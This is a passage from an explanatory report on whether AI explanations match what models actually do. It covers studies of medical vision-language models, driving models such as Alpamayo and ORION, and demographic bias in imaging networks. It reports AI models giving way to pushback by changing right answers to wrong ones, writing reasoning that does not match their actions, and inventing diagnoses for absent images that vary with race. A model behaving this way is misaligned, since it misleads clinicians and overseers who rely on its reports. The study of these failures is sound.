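| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
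| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2% (finding questions only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers did not depend on the disease. Three vision-language models and RAD-DINO, an image classifier that receives no text, did use the X-ray, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the right answer was reversed.

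They didn't necessarily ignore the image half the time, because a model that misreads the new X-ray can also keep its answer. Suppose a system judges each X-ray separately and is right 70% of the time. If an X-ray it judged correctly is swapped for one with the opposite label, it will misread the new one 30% of the time and keep its answer. If the new X-ray has the same label, it will change its answer 30% of the time. Gemma changed its answers less often than such a system would in both tests, which suggests that the question influenced it too. But RAD-DINO kept about 40% of its correct answers with no question to read, so misread X-rays probably explain much of the result.

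The text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two models that received the X-rays. That score leaves out questions it declined to answer, but it would still score 49.8% if those counted as wrong. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on a group of questions where every finding was present. For questions that could only be answered from the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. On this measure, the text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemma scored 63.4%.

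Comparisons with doctors can be misleading for the same reason. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. Covering an equally large region elsewhere, usually the mirror position in the chest, changed 9.6% to 15.3%. The marked region therefore mattered, but most correct answers did not change when it was covered. This is not necessarily a fault in the models. The same test changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and only 13.3% of another's, so there may be enough evidence outside the marked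 region.

The models' confidence also did not indicate which answers depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% for those that stayed the same.

### When the text and the scan disagree

In practice, a model often receives notes or an earlier report along with the scan. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models chest X-rays with text about the patient and asked whether the X-rays were normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they replaced the X-ray instead and kept the original text and label, accuracy was 82%. Gemini 3 Pro gave almost the same results.

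Relying on the text was reasonable in this test, because GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the X-ray alone. But someone who asks for a second opinion on a scan wants to know if the scan contradicts the notes, and these models would rarely have told them. Irrelevant text was less of a problem for the strongest models. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one about a knee, reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% and the older LLaVA 1.5's from 79% to 66%.

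In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with similar ones that had a different correct answer. The scores of small open models fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. But medical images of the same body part look much alike, so a model could have examined both images and failed to detect the difference. In the image pairs that the researchers collected for training, the average similarity was above 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

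### Written reasoning about scans

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared short direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on five sets of medical questions. Step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy for all seven models.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4% | 61.9% |
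| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% |

Wu and colleagues think that the models first misdescribe the scan and then reason from that description. To test this, they gave four of the models a box around the relevant region and a description from a stronger model. On one benchmark, this help raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy with reasoning from 66.2% to 84.5%, slightly higher than when it had the same help but answered directly. Incorrect boxes and descriptions made the reasoning much worse.

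The explanation fits these results, but a good description may contain the answer, so the improvement is not clear evidence that the model saw the scan better. The two prompts also required different answer formats, which might explain part of the drop in some models. Reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, although those cases included a written description of the patient.

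A doctor who doubts an answer might ask the model whether it is sure. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conviction Without Evidence*, using 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam with either the real image or a blank one. After one request to reconsider, the model abandoned 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When told that three specialists agreed on a different answer, it abandoned 94.4% with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Keeping an answer when challenged was therefore no sign that the model had used the image.

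The test has a weakness, because for most questions the answers given with the real image may not have depended on it either. In earlier runs, the model had consistently answered 38 of the questions correctly with or without the image, and just four correctly only with it. But the model also abandoned its answers to those four questions at the first challenge. The challenges were harmful as well as uninformative. Among the 38 questions, 100 answers had changed by the tenth challenge, 99 of them from right to wrong.

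Editing a model's reasoning tests more directly whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one medical detail in a model's reasoning, such as "left" to "right", so that it implied a different answer. They then either presented the edited text in the prompt as evidence that the model should trust, or inserted it as if the model had just written it.

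LLaVA-Med switched to the answer the text implied 33.3% of the time when the text was presented as evidence and 73.5% when it appeared as the model's own writing. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Someone who used only the evidence version would have concluded that LLaVA-Med's answers depended little on its reasoning. That version could also overstate how much MedGemma's answers depended on its reasoning, because some of the changes came from the user's instruction to trust the evidence. Without that instruction, MedGemma changed 46.9% of its answers instead of 55.9%.

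Both models also followed changes to some details more often than others. When the edit was inserted as the model's own writing, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of changes to whether something was present, but only 17.2% of changes between left and right. MedGemma followed 74.3% of the presence changes and 47.4% of the left-right changes. The left-right figures come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. Also, changing "no fracture" to "a fracture" practically states the answer to a yes-or-no question. Still, a model that writes "left" and then answers as if it had written "right" could contribute to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

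### What doctors and regulators can ask for

A doctor can treat a heat map as a suggestion about where to look. A visible lesion at the marked spot is not evidence that the network used it, and an unmarked area may still contain disease. If the map marks a letter or the edge of the scan, the doctor has reason to ask the manufacturer to test the network with that part changed.

A doctor can check each statement in a written rationale against the scan. A false statement is a good reason to distrust the answer, but true statements don't show that the answer depended on them. *GPT Fusion* (2026), a melanoma system that combines image classifiers with a language model, sensibly treats its rationales as records for later audits and not as grounds for a doctor to rely on a diagnosis, because its developers had not tested whether the rationales were faithful. Explanations can still improve decisions.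 In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists' accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's answer alone.

A hospital can learn more by using its own scans to test the system. The swap test needs only scans with known diagnoses and a way to submit them, not access to the network's parameters. The hospital should include patients without the disease, so that a system can't score well by labeling every scan positive. It should also include patients who have not yet been treated, so that the system can't rely on chest tubes to identify the disease.

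The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support programs from US medical device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for their recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however good its explanations are.

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and explain its logic when that information is available. The principles are not binding, and they do not prescribe heat maps or a particular test of faithfulness. A buyer who wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on the scan may therefore have to request an intervention test separately.

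## Driving and other transport

A doctor can compare a written rationale with the scan before acting on it, but a car may already be braking by the time anyone reads "slow for the pedestrian". People will mostly read such explanations afterwards, to judge whether the system had a good reason for what it did. Like the people who rated the railway system, they may approve of an explanation because it would be a good reason to brake, whether or not it was the actual cause.

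### From camera images to a path

A driving model with written reasoning, which researchers call a vision-language-action model, receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and often a navigation instruction. It writes one or more sentences and plans a path, a list of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. If *x* stands for all the inputs, *c* for the written reasoning and *a* for the path, the model works in two steps:

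*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The sign ~ means the model draws a result at random according to these probabilities. The reasoning is a real input if changing *c* would change which paths are likely, and a by-product if *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) is the same for every *c*.

Some designs make the reasoning a by-product from the start. In OmniDrive, for example, the part that plans the path never receives the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, excluded it for this reason. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested four models in which the text can reach the path:

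- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for small movements of the car.
- Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, both from Nvidia, write a single sentence. A separate decoder then turns random noise into a path in several steps, using the camera images and the language model's internal record of the sentence.
- ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and what to do. Its planner then works from a compressed summary of the language model's internal state.

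A driving model can have a connection between its written reasoning and its planned path and hardly use it. Training rewards paths that resemble a human driver's, and the model can often predict those paths well from other inputs. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, cite earlier work in which models planned competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation signals. For example, a car that has been going straight at a steady speed will usually continue to do so, and a model can predict this without a description of the road ahead.

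### Changing the words but not the scene

Manalu and colleagues kept the images, the car's motion and the random seed the same, replaced the model's reasoning with an edited version, and let the model plan again. They measured how far the path moved by averaging the distance between matching points:

*D* = (1/*H*) Σₜ ‖*w*ₜ − *w*′ₜ‖

Here *w*ₜ and *w*′ₜ are the points that the old and new paths reach at step *t*, and *H* is the number of points.

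A path can move merely because the wording is different. For each scene, the researchers therefore also inserted a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = *D*(edited meaning) − *D*(paraphrase)

They then blanked the cameras and compared the other effects with the resulting change. In an invented example, changing the meaning moves the path by 0.9 m, paraphrasing moves it by 0.3 m, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 m. Subtracting the paraphrase effect leaves 0.6 m due to meaning, or 20% of the blanking effect.

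Three of the edits changed the meaning of the decision: a language model rewrote it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), a template negated it, or a decision from another scene replaced it. Two other edits tested whether the driving model needed any text, by deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The table gives the effects as a share of the blanking effect, calculated from the distances Manalu and colleagues report. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of real driving scenes.

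| Model and scenes | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 16.6% |
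| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to changes in the meaning of its text, but the largest effect of these changes was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence also had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model would apparently have planned much the same path without it, presumably because the images and the car's motion already pointed to that path. As with the five-legged table, the sentence may still have some influence, and a wrong one could mislead the model.

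The percentages can understate the effect of meaning because they compare it with an extreme case, a car without cameras. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the car about 2.1 m further at the end of the path than a paraphrase did, or 22.6% of the blanking effect. Two metres can matter a great deal next to a pedestrian. However, *D* measures distance, not direction, so a path could move a long way without doing what the new sentence recommended.

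### Agreement without dependence

A simpler check is to compare the car's path with the direction given in the model's reasoning. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's reasoning mentioned moving left or right and noted on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and in 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. However, changing the meaning of the reasoning had moved AutoVLA's path very little, so someone who saw only these figures would probably conclude wrongly that the model acts on its reasoning.

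The text and the path can agree because both depend on something else. AutoVLA receives driving instructions along with the images, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, as could the shape of the road.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its path depended most on the meaning of the text, but matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss. Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 scenes.

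The measure may partly explain this result. The Alpamayo models often describe small movements, such as a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. If the road bends left, a car can nudge right and still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 m apart, compared with 0.01 m for Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's larger gap suggests that many of its paths were full turns, which are much easier to classify. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, report that Alpamayo-R1's nudges matched its words every time. However, they give rules for recognising a stop, a slowdown and a turn in a path but none for a nudge, so this figure is not conclusive.

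*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case of agreement without dependence. The Uber team tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator, using scenes that each contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. They compared the speed recommendations in the text with what the model then did, and counted any plausible overlap as agreement.

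ORION's driving matched its own text 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5 did much worse in some scenes, with a match rate of 13% when it was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and were already crawling while their text still recommended slowing down. This mismatch in timing doesn't show that the text had no influence.

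Before inserting other texts, the researchers put each model's own text back in by the same method as a control, which left the path essentially unchanged. They then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step on an empty city road. It shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 m at three seconds. Shuffling all its words gave almost the same result (81.4% of steps and 0.429 m). Replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened the path by 0.846 m.

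The original text described a clear road and advised maintaining speed rather than braking. When the researchers inserted texts that called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, ORION drove faster, at more than 8 m/s compared with its usual 6.45 m/s.

If the test had measured only whether new text changes the path, ORION's reasoning would have counted as influential. The shuffled version shows that the text's influence didn't depend on its meaning, and the pedestrian text shows that the influence could even be in the wrong direction. ORION was trained to drive in this simulator, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result. The result also fits the KAIST findings on real photographs, where removing the text affected ORION more than changing its meaning.

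### A car that was not there

Alpamayo-1.5 behaved very differently in the same simulator. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about stopping for a car that blocked the lane, the model braked on an empty road. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 m less than without the sentence, about a third of the route. A sentence about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 m.

On an empty suburban road, the model got stuck in all four attempts after writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced its sentences with one about a clear road, it completed the route every time, so the false descriptions had apparently caused it to get stuck.

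They also inserted the clear-road sentence when something was in the way. The model always stopped without the sentence, but with it the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, apparently because the car was too conspicuous for the sentence to override.

These numbers are small, but they show a risk of faithful reasoning, which is that if the path depends on the sentence, a false sentence can cause a crash. ORION's text was useless as an explanation, but a false statement in it would also have done less harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a safe system might need to catch false statements before they reach the planner, or limit how far the text can override the cameras.

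### Three tests of Alpamayo-1.5

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5, that its reasoning was ornamental. They used a real scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light, and replaced the model's reasoning with five different texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. The planned paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's recent motion.

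One study found a difference of 20 m, another found a modest effect, and a third found none. Much of the gap between the first two comes from measuring different things. The KAIST team changed one sentence and measured one planned path. In the Uber simulation, the false sentence was present at every step, and each slightly shorter path left the car further behind. Nguyen and colleagues also measured single planned paths, which the imaginary car shortened by only 0.39 m at two seconds. When the simulated car drove the altered paths, it was 2.1 m behind after two seconds and 20.1 m behind after 5.9 seconds.

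The inserted texts also differed. An instruction to stop for a blocked lane requires a large change to a moving car's path. Many of the KAIST edits required a smaller change, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, so even a model that followed them perfectly would have changed its path less.

Unfamiliar images probably also increased the effect. Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that simulated streets may make the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text. They therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because Manalu and colleagues also found that meaning mattered in tests with real scenes in the format the model was built for.

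The result from Chembu and colleagues is the weakest of the three. It rests on a single scene, and they judged the paths by eye from plots. They also describe no control like Uber's, which confirmed that inserted text reached the planner exactly as the model's own text would. The inserted text had no effect even when the cameras and motion were hidden and the planner had little other information, which suggests that the text may never have reached the planner.

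On balance, Alpamayo-1.5's path seems to depend on what its sentence means, though much less than on what its cameras show. It is still unknown how far small changes would add up on a real road, because the only test in which the car drove the altered paths used a simulator that the model had not been trained on.

The effect was much weaker in the older Alpamayo-R1, where the imaginary car shortened a single plan by 0.07 m, compared with 0.39 m in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded Alpamayo-1.5 for matching its actions to its reasoning, but they also write that it has a stronger language model and more training data. The KAIST team describes the two models as differing only in their final training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about the other changes, we can't tell from this comparison which change strengthened the effect.

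### Knowing the cause and acting on it

A model might still understand what matters in a scene without mentioning it. Chembu and colleagues tested this with 7,285 questions about real driving scenes. They sorted the visible objects by whether removing them would change how the car was driving. A green light counts as a cause if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is not yet a cause but could become one within half a second, and a car parked out of the way is irrelevant.

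The best of 13 models, a general vision-language model not trained to plan paths, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which comes from the same model family, scored 36.9%. Eight of the ten driving models did better on questions about real causes than on questions about irrelevant objects, which suggests they tended to treat anything conspicuous as a cause.

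Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had little correlation with error in the planned path (about −0.1), though the models were too few and too different in design to rule out a moderate link. The researchers also asked the models to plan again under a changed premise, such as a light that had turned red. ORION, which had answered 57% of the questions correctly, kept essentially the same path 98.7% of the time.

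Changing the scene is a more direct test than describing a change in words. Manalu and colleagues removed an object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera image. They discarded any edit that left visible traces. The final set contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

After an object was removed from the image, the models' new reasoning never treated it as still there, but their planned paths did not always match that reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet it planned almost the same path. The study does not report how many such mismatches occurred.

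### Hiding the cause of an accident

Oh and Lee compared models with people by masking parts of videos recorded just before an accident. They covered the object that would cause the accident, an irrelevant object, or part of the background. The models then chose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. People changed their decision far more often when the cause was hidden than in the other two cases. Most of the models changed theirs about equally often in all three.

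| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to ask "what if" | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |

A model that changes nearly half its decisions when part of the background disappears is either very unstable or reacting to the mask. If the mask causes most of the changes, it could hide a real response to the missing object. Careful removal like the KAIST team's would make a better test. The models were also small, general vision-language models that Oh and Lee had tuned on accident videos. These models chose one of three actions rather than planning a path, so the result may not hold for a model like Alpamayo.

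The last row of the table shows an attempt to improve the model's reasoning. Before deciding, the model wrote and answered a "what if" question, such as "what if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal?" These questions mainly made the model more cautious, though they look like careful thought about causes. Qwen correctly chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7%. But on ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without the questions.

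Standard scores can hide a tendency like this. In a further test on ordinary driving, Oh and Lee looked at 2,286 scenes in which the recorded driver had moved at least 0.3 m to one side. A model trained without "what if" reasoning planned such a movement in 17.9% of them, and a model trained with it did so in only 6.0%. Most recorded paths are nearly straight, so a model that seldom steers can still have a low average error, which a developer could easily mistake for better reasoning.

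### Explanations as warning signals

An explanation can be useful without being faithful if something about it shows that the planned path is likely to be wrong. Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 real driving clips, changing only the random seed, and the explanation changed in 88 clips. A change in wording would therefore be a poor alarm on its own, because it would go off for most clips.

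A poor fit between the explanation and the rest of the evidence was a better warning of a bad path. The researchers scored each sentence on whether it mentioned the objects that were nearby and whether the path matched the action it described. When the combined score was below one half, the path's average error was 2.28 m, compared with 1.69 m for higher scores, a difference of 34.5%. A bad sentence would still be a reason for caution even if it hadn't influenced the path, because a confusing scene might produce both a bad sentence and a bad path.

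It is less clear how useful the warning would be in practice. Errors varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 m. The error exceeded 5 m in 21 of the 300 runs, but the study doesn't report how many of those runs had a low score, which the designer of an alarm would most want to know.

The score for objects also has problems. It depends on a reliable list of what is around the car, so a real car would need a separate detector. It counts people up to 30 m ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 m to the side. The researchers report 94 cases in which the model failed to mention a pedestrian, but some of those pedestrians may have been irrelevant to the drive. A one-sentence explanation that gives only the reason for braking will often score badly.

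Comparing the sentence with the planned path is simpler, because the car already has both. In 37.9% of the cases where Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it would stop, its planned path kept going. A program could detect this mismatch before the car moved and hand control to a more cautious system. This check would help less with a model like ORION, whose words and actions nearly always agree.

When Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each one, the path changed in nearly all of 265 runs. In 38 runs (14.3%), the path changed but the explanation stayed exactly the same, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change. In 83.4%, both changed, and the researchers class these responses as faithful. That seems too generous, because the explanations usually changed between runs even when the video did not.

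### Reconstructing a decision after a crash

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and its log contains the sentence "slow for the pedestrian". If the car was running ORION, the sentence would be almost no evidence about why it moved as it did, so it would be little reason to conclude that the system had noticed the pedestrian and braked too late. The sentence would be better evidence if the car was running Alpamayo-1.5, and if that system's log had instead described a clear road, the description might have helped cause the crash.

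The experiments in this section suggest how an investigator could find out what the car's path depended on. The car would need to have saved its camera images, its recent motion, any navigation instruction, the random seed and the exact version of the model. The investigator would first rerun the model on the unchanged inputs to check that it produces the same path. Removing the pedestrian from the images would then show whether the path had depended on the pedestrian. Replacing the sentence, once with a paraphrase and once with its opposite, would show whether the path had depended on the words.

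The investigator should repeat each test with other seeds, because the result of a single run might be due to chance. One altered plan may also understate the effect of a false sentence, so the investigator would have to simulate the whole approach to learn whether a different sentence would have prevented the crash.

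## Decisions about people

An investigator can remove a pedestrian from an image and rerun a car's software to see whether its decision changes. This test is harder to apply to decisions about people, because the evidence may be a person's race, age or sex, which can't simply be painted out. A decision can also depend on one of these traits indirectly, as with the network that used hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses.

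### A more accurate network can be less fair

In an invented example, a network looks for a disease in scans from two groups of 1,000 patients. The disease affects 500 patients in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, a visible sign appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If the network relies only on this sign, it is right 80% of the time.

A network that can also tell the groups apart can do better by calling everyone in group B healthy, because even among the 260 patients in that group who have the sign, only 80 are ill.

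| Evidence used | Overall accuracy | Ill patients missed in group A | Ill patients missed in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Sign and group | 85% | 20% | 100% |

Anyone who compared only accuracy would choose the second network. Its explanations for group A would point to the sign, so they could look fair even if the model is not.

Counting the missed cases in each group would reveal the problem with this network, but equal error rates at one hospital do not rule out that a network uses group membership. Its errors might happen to balance there but not at a hospital where the disease is distributed differently. Patients may also object to being called healthy because of their group, even if the answer is right, on the grounds that their own scan was not properly assessed for disease.

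### Race in medical scans

Radiologists have generally assumed that a scan does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. This range includes results on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

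To find out what the networks were using, the researchers first tested whether known differences between groups of patients could predict race without the image.

| Information used instead of the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

None of these came close to the networks' results. Removing the brightest parts of chest X-rays, where differences in bone density would show, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race, so this was not the same shortcut as the hospital markers in the pneumonia study.

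Gichoya and colleagues also looked for where the signal was in the image. When they filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse structure, the networks could still use what remained. Without the coarse structure, the networks performed well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They also did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Covering the regions that heat maps marked lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

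Health differences may contribute more to the signal than the table suggests, because a network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases across races had an AUC of only 0.75. The finding also does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race much less accurately, apparently by using other known differences between the patients.

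Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could see race in these scans. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a chest X-ray model with radiologists and found that the model picked up far more demographic information, including race, than they could.

A human reviewer therefore can't tell by looking whether the network used race. If a heat map marks lung tissue, where evidence of disease should be, the same tissue may also carry the signal for race. Testing the network by editing the image is also difficult, because nobody knows what to edit. Researchers can still compare the network's errors between groups, or check whether its internal features encode race.

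### Fairness at a new hospital

A network that can learn to recognise race when trained to do so won't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this with 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston, plus smaller tests on photographs of skin and eyes. Each X-ray network learned to detect one of three conditions or to recognise that an X-ray showed no disease. The researchers then froze the network's features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. The better this classifier did, the more information about the trait the network had kept.

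They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the errors most likely to delay treatment, which are missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, the gap reached 30%. Networks that kept more information about a trait also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays without disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

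Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, but acknowledge that a network can encode a trait without using it. Some of the gap between age groups could also arise because disease is harder to recognise in one of them. Better evidence comes from training methods that penalise a network for keeping information about the trait. At the original hospital, some of these methods nearly closed the gap with little loss in overall performance. However, such training may change other features too, so the result does not isolate the effect of that information. For some tasks, the fairer networks' probabilities also varied more in reliability between groups.

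The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared the networks' fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and trait. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and it was weakly positive in three more. Overall accuracy, however, carried over well in all 16.

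One network, trained in California to recognise X-rays without disease, classified ill men and ill women as healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men. A hospital that relied on the developer's fairness figures would not have expected this difference.

Networks chosen because their features contained the least information about the trait stayed fairer elsewhere than networks chosen for having the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex because only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race, so each race comparison involved just one outside collection.

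Removing all traces of a trait is not always right. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, and a network that ignored it could be less accurate for everyone. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on a trait should match the trait's causal effect. That effect is often unknown for race because race may affect health indirectly, for example through income.

More recent models still have this problem. In the comparison with radiologists on five collections of chest X-rays, the vision-language model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists. It missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering training images made networks fairer and less able to detect race, so the problem can be reduced even though nobody has located the signal.

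### Diagnoses from a description of the patient

A model that also reads text can get the patient's race directly from the notes. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested how three models would respond to a description of the patient alone. The prompt stated that one image was attached when there was none. It then gave a description such as "I am a 65-year-old white man" and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a skin mole. The descriptions combined two ages, two sexes and three races (white, Black and "brown"), and one more version of the prompt had no description. Each model received each version 100 times, for a total of 11,700 requests.

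The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning, and they could leave the diagnosis empty. The table shows the most common diagnosis for four of the 12 descriptions and how often the model gave it.

| Model and supposed image | White man, 32 | Black man, 32 | White man, 65 | Black man, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chest X-ray | Collapsed lung, 54% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | COPD, 41% | Sarcoidosis, 34% |
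| GPT-5.4, brain scan | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Glioma, 63% | Meningioma, 38% |
| GPT-5.4, skin mole | Harmless mole, 47% | Harmless mole, 43% | Melanoma, 40% | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, chest X-ray | None | Sarcoidosis, 43% | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7, skin mole | Harmless mole, 3% | None | Melanoma, 94% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chest X-ray | None | None | Normal, 1% | None |

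GPT-5.4 named diagnoses for every description and every type of image. Claude did so in only six of the 36 combinations, but in one of them it diagnosed melanoma almost every time. Gemini rarely named a diagnosis, and its answers hardly depended on the description.

The differences could affect treatment. GPT-5.4's most common answer was a dangerous cancer for an older white man's mole, but seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, for an older Black man's. Rewording the prompt without changing the description had much less effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude, so phrasing alone did not explain the shifts. But Claude's melanoma diagnoses disappeared when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", so an auditor who chose the second wording would have found nothing wrong.

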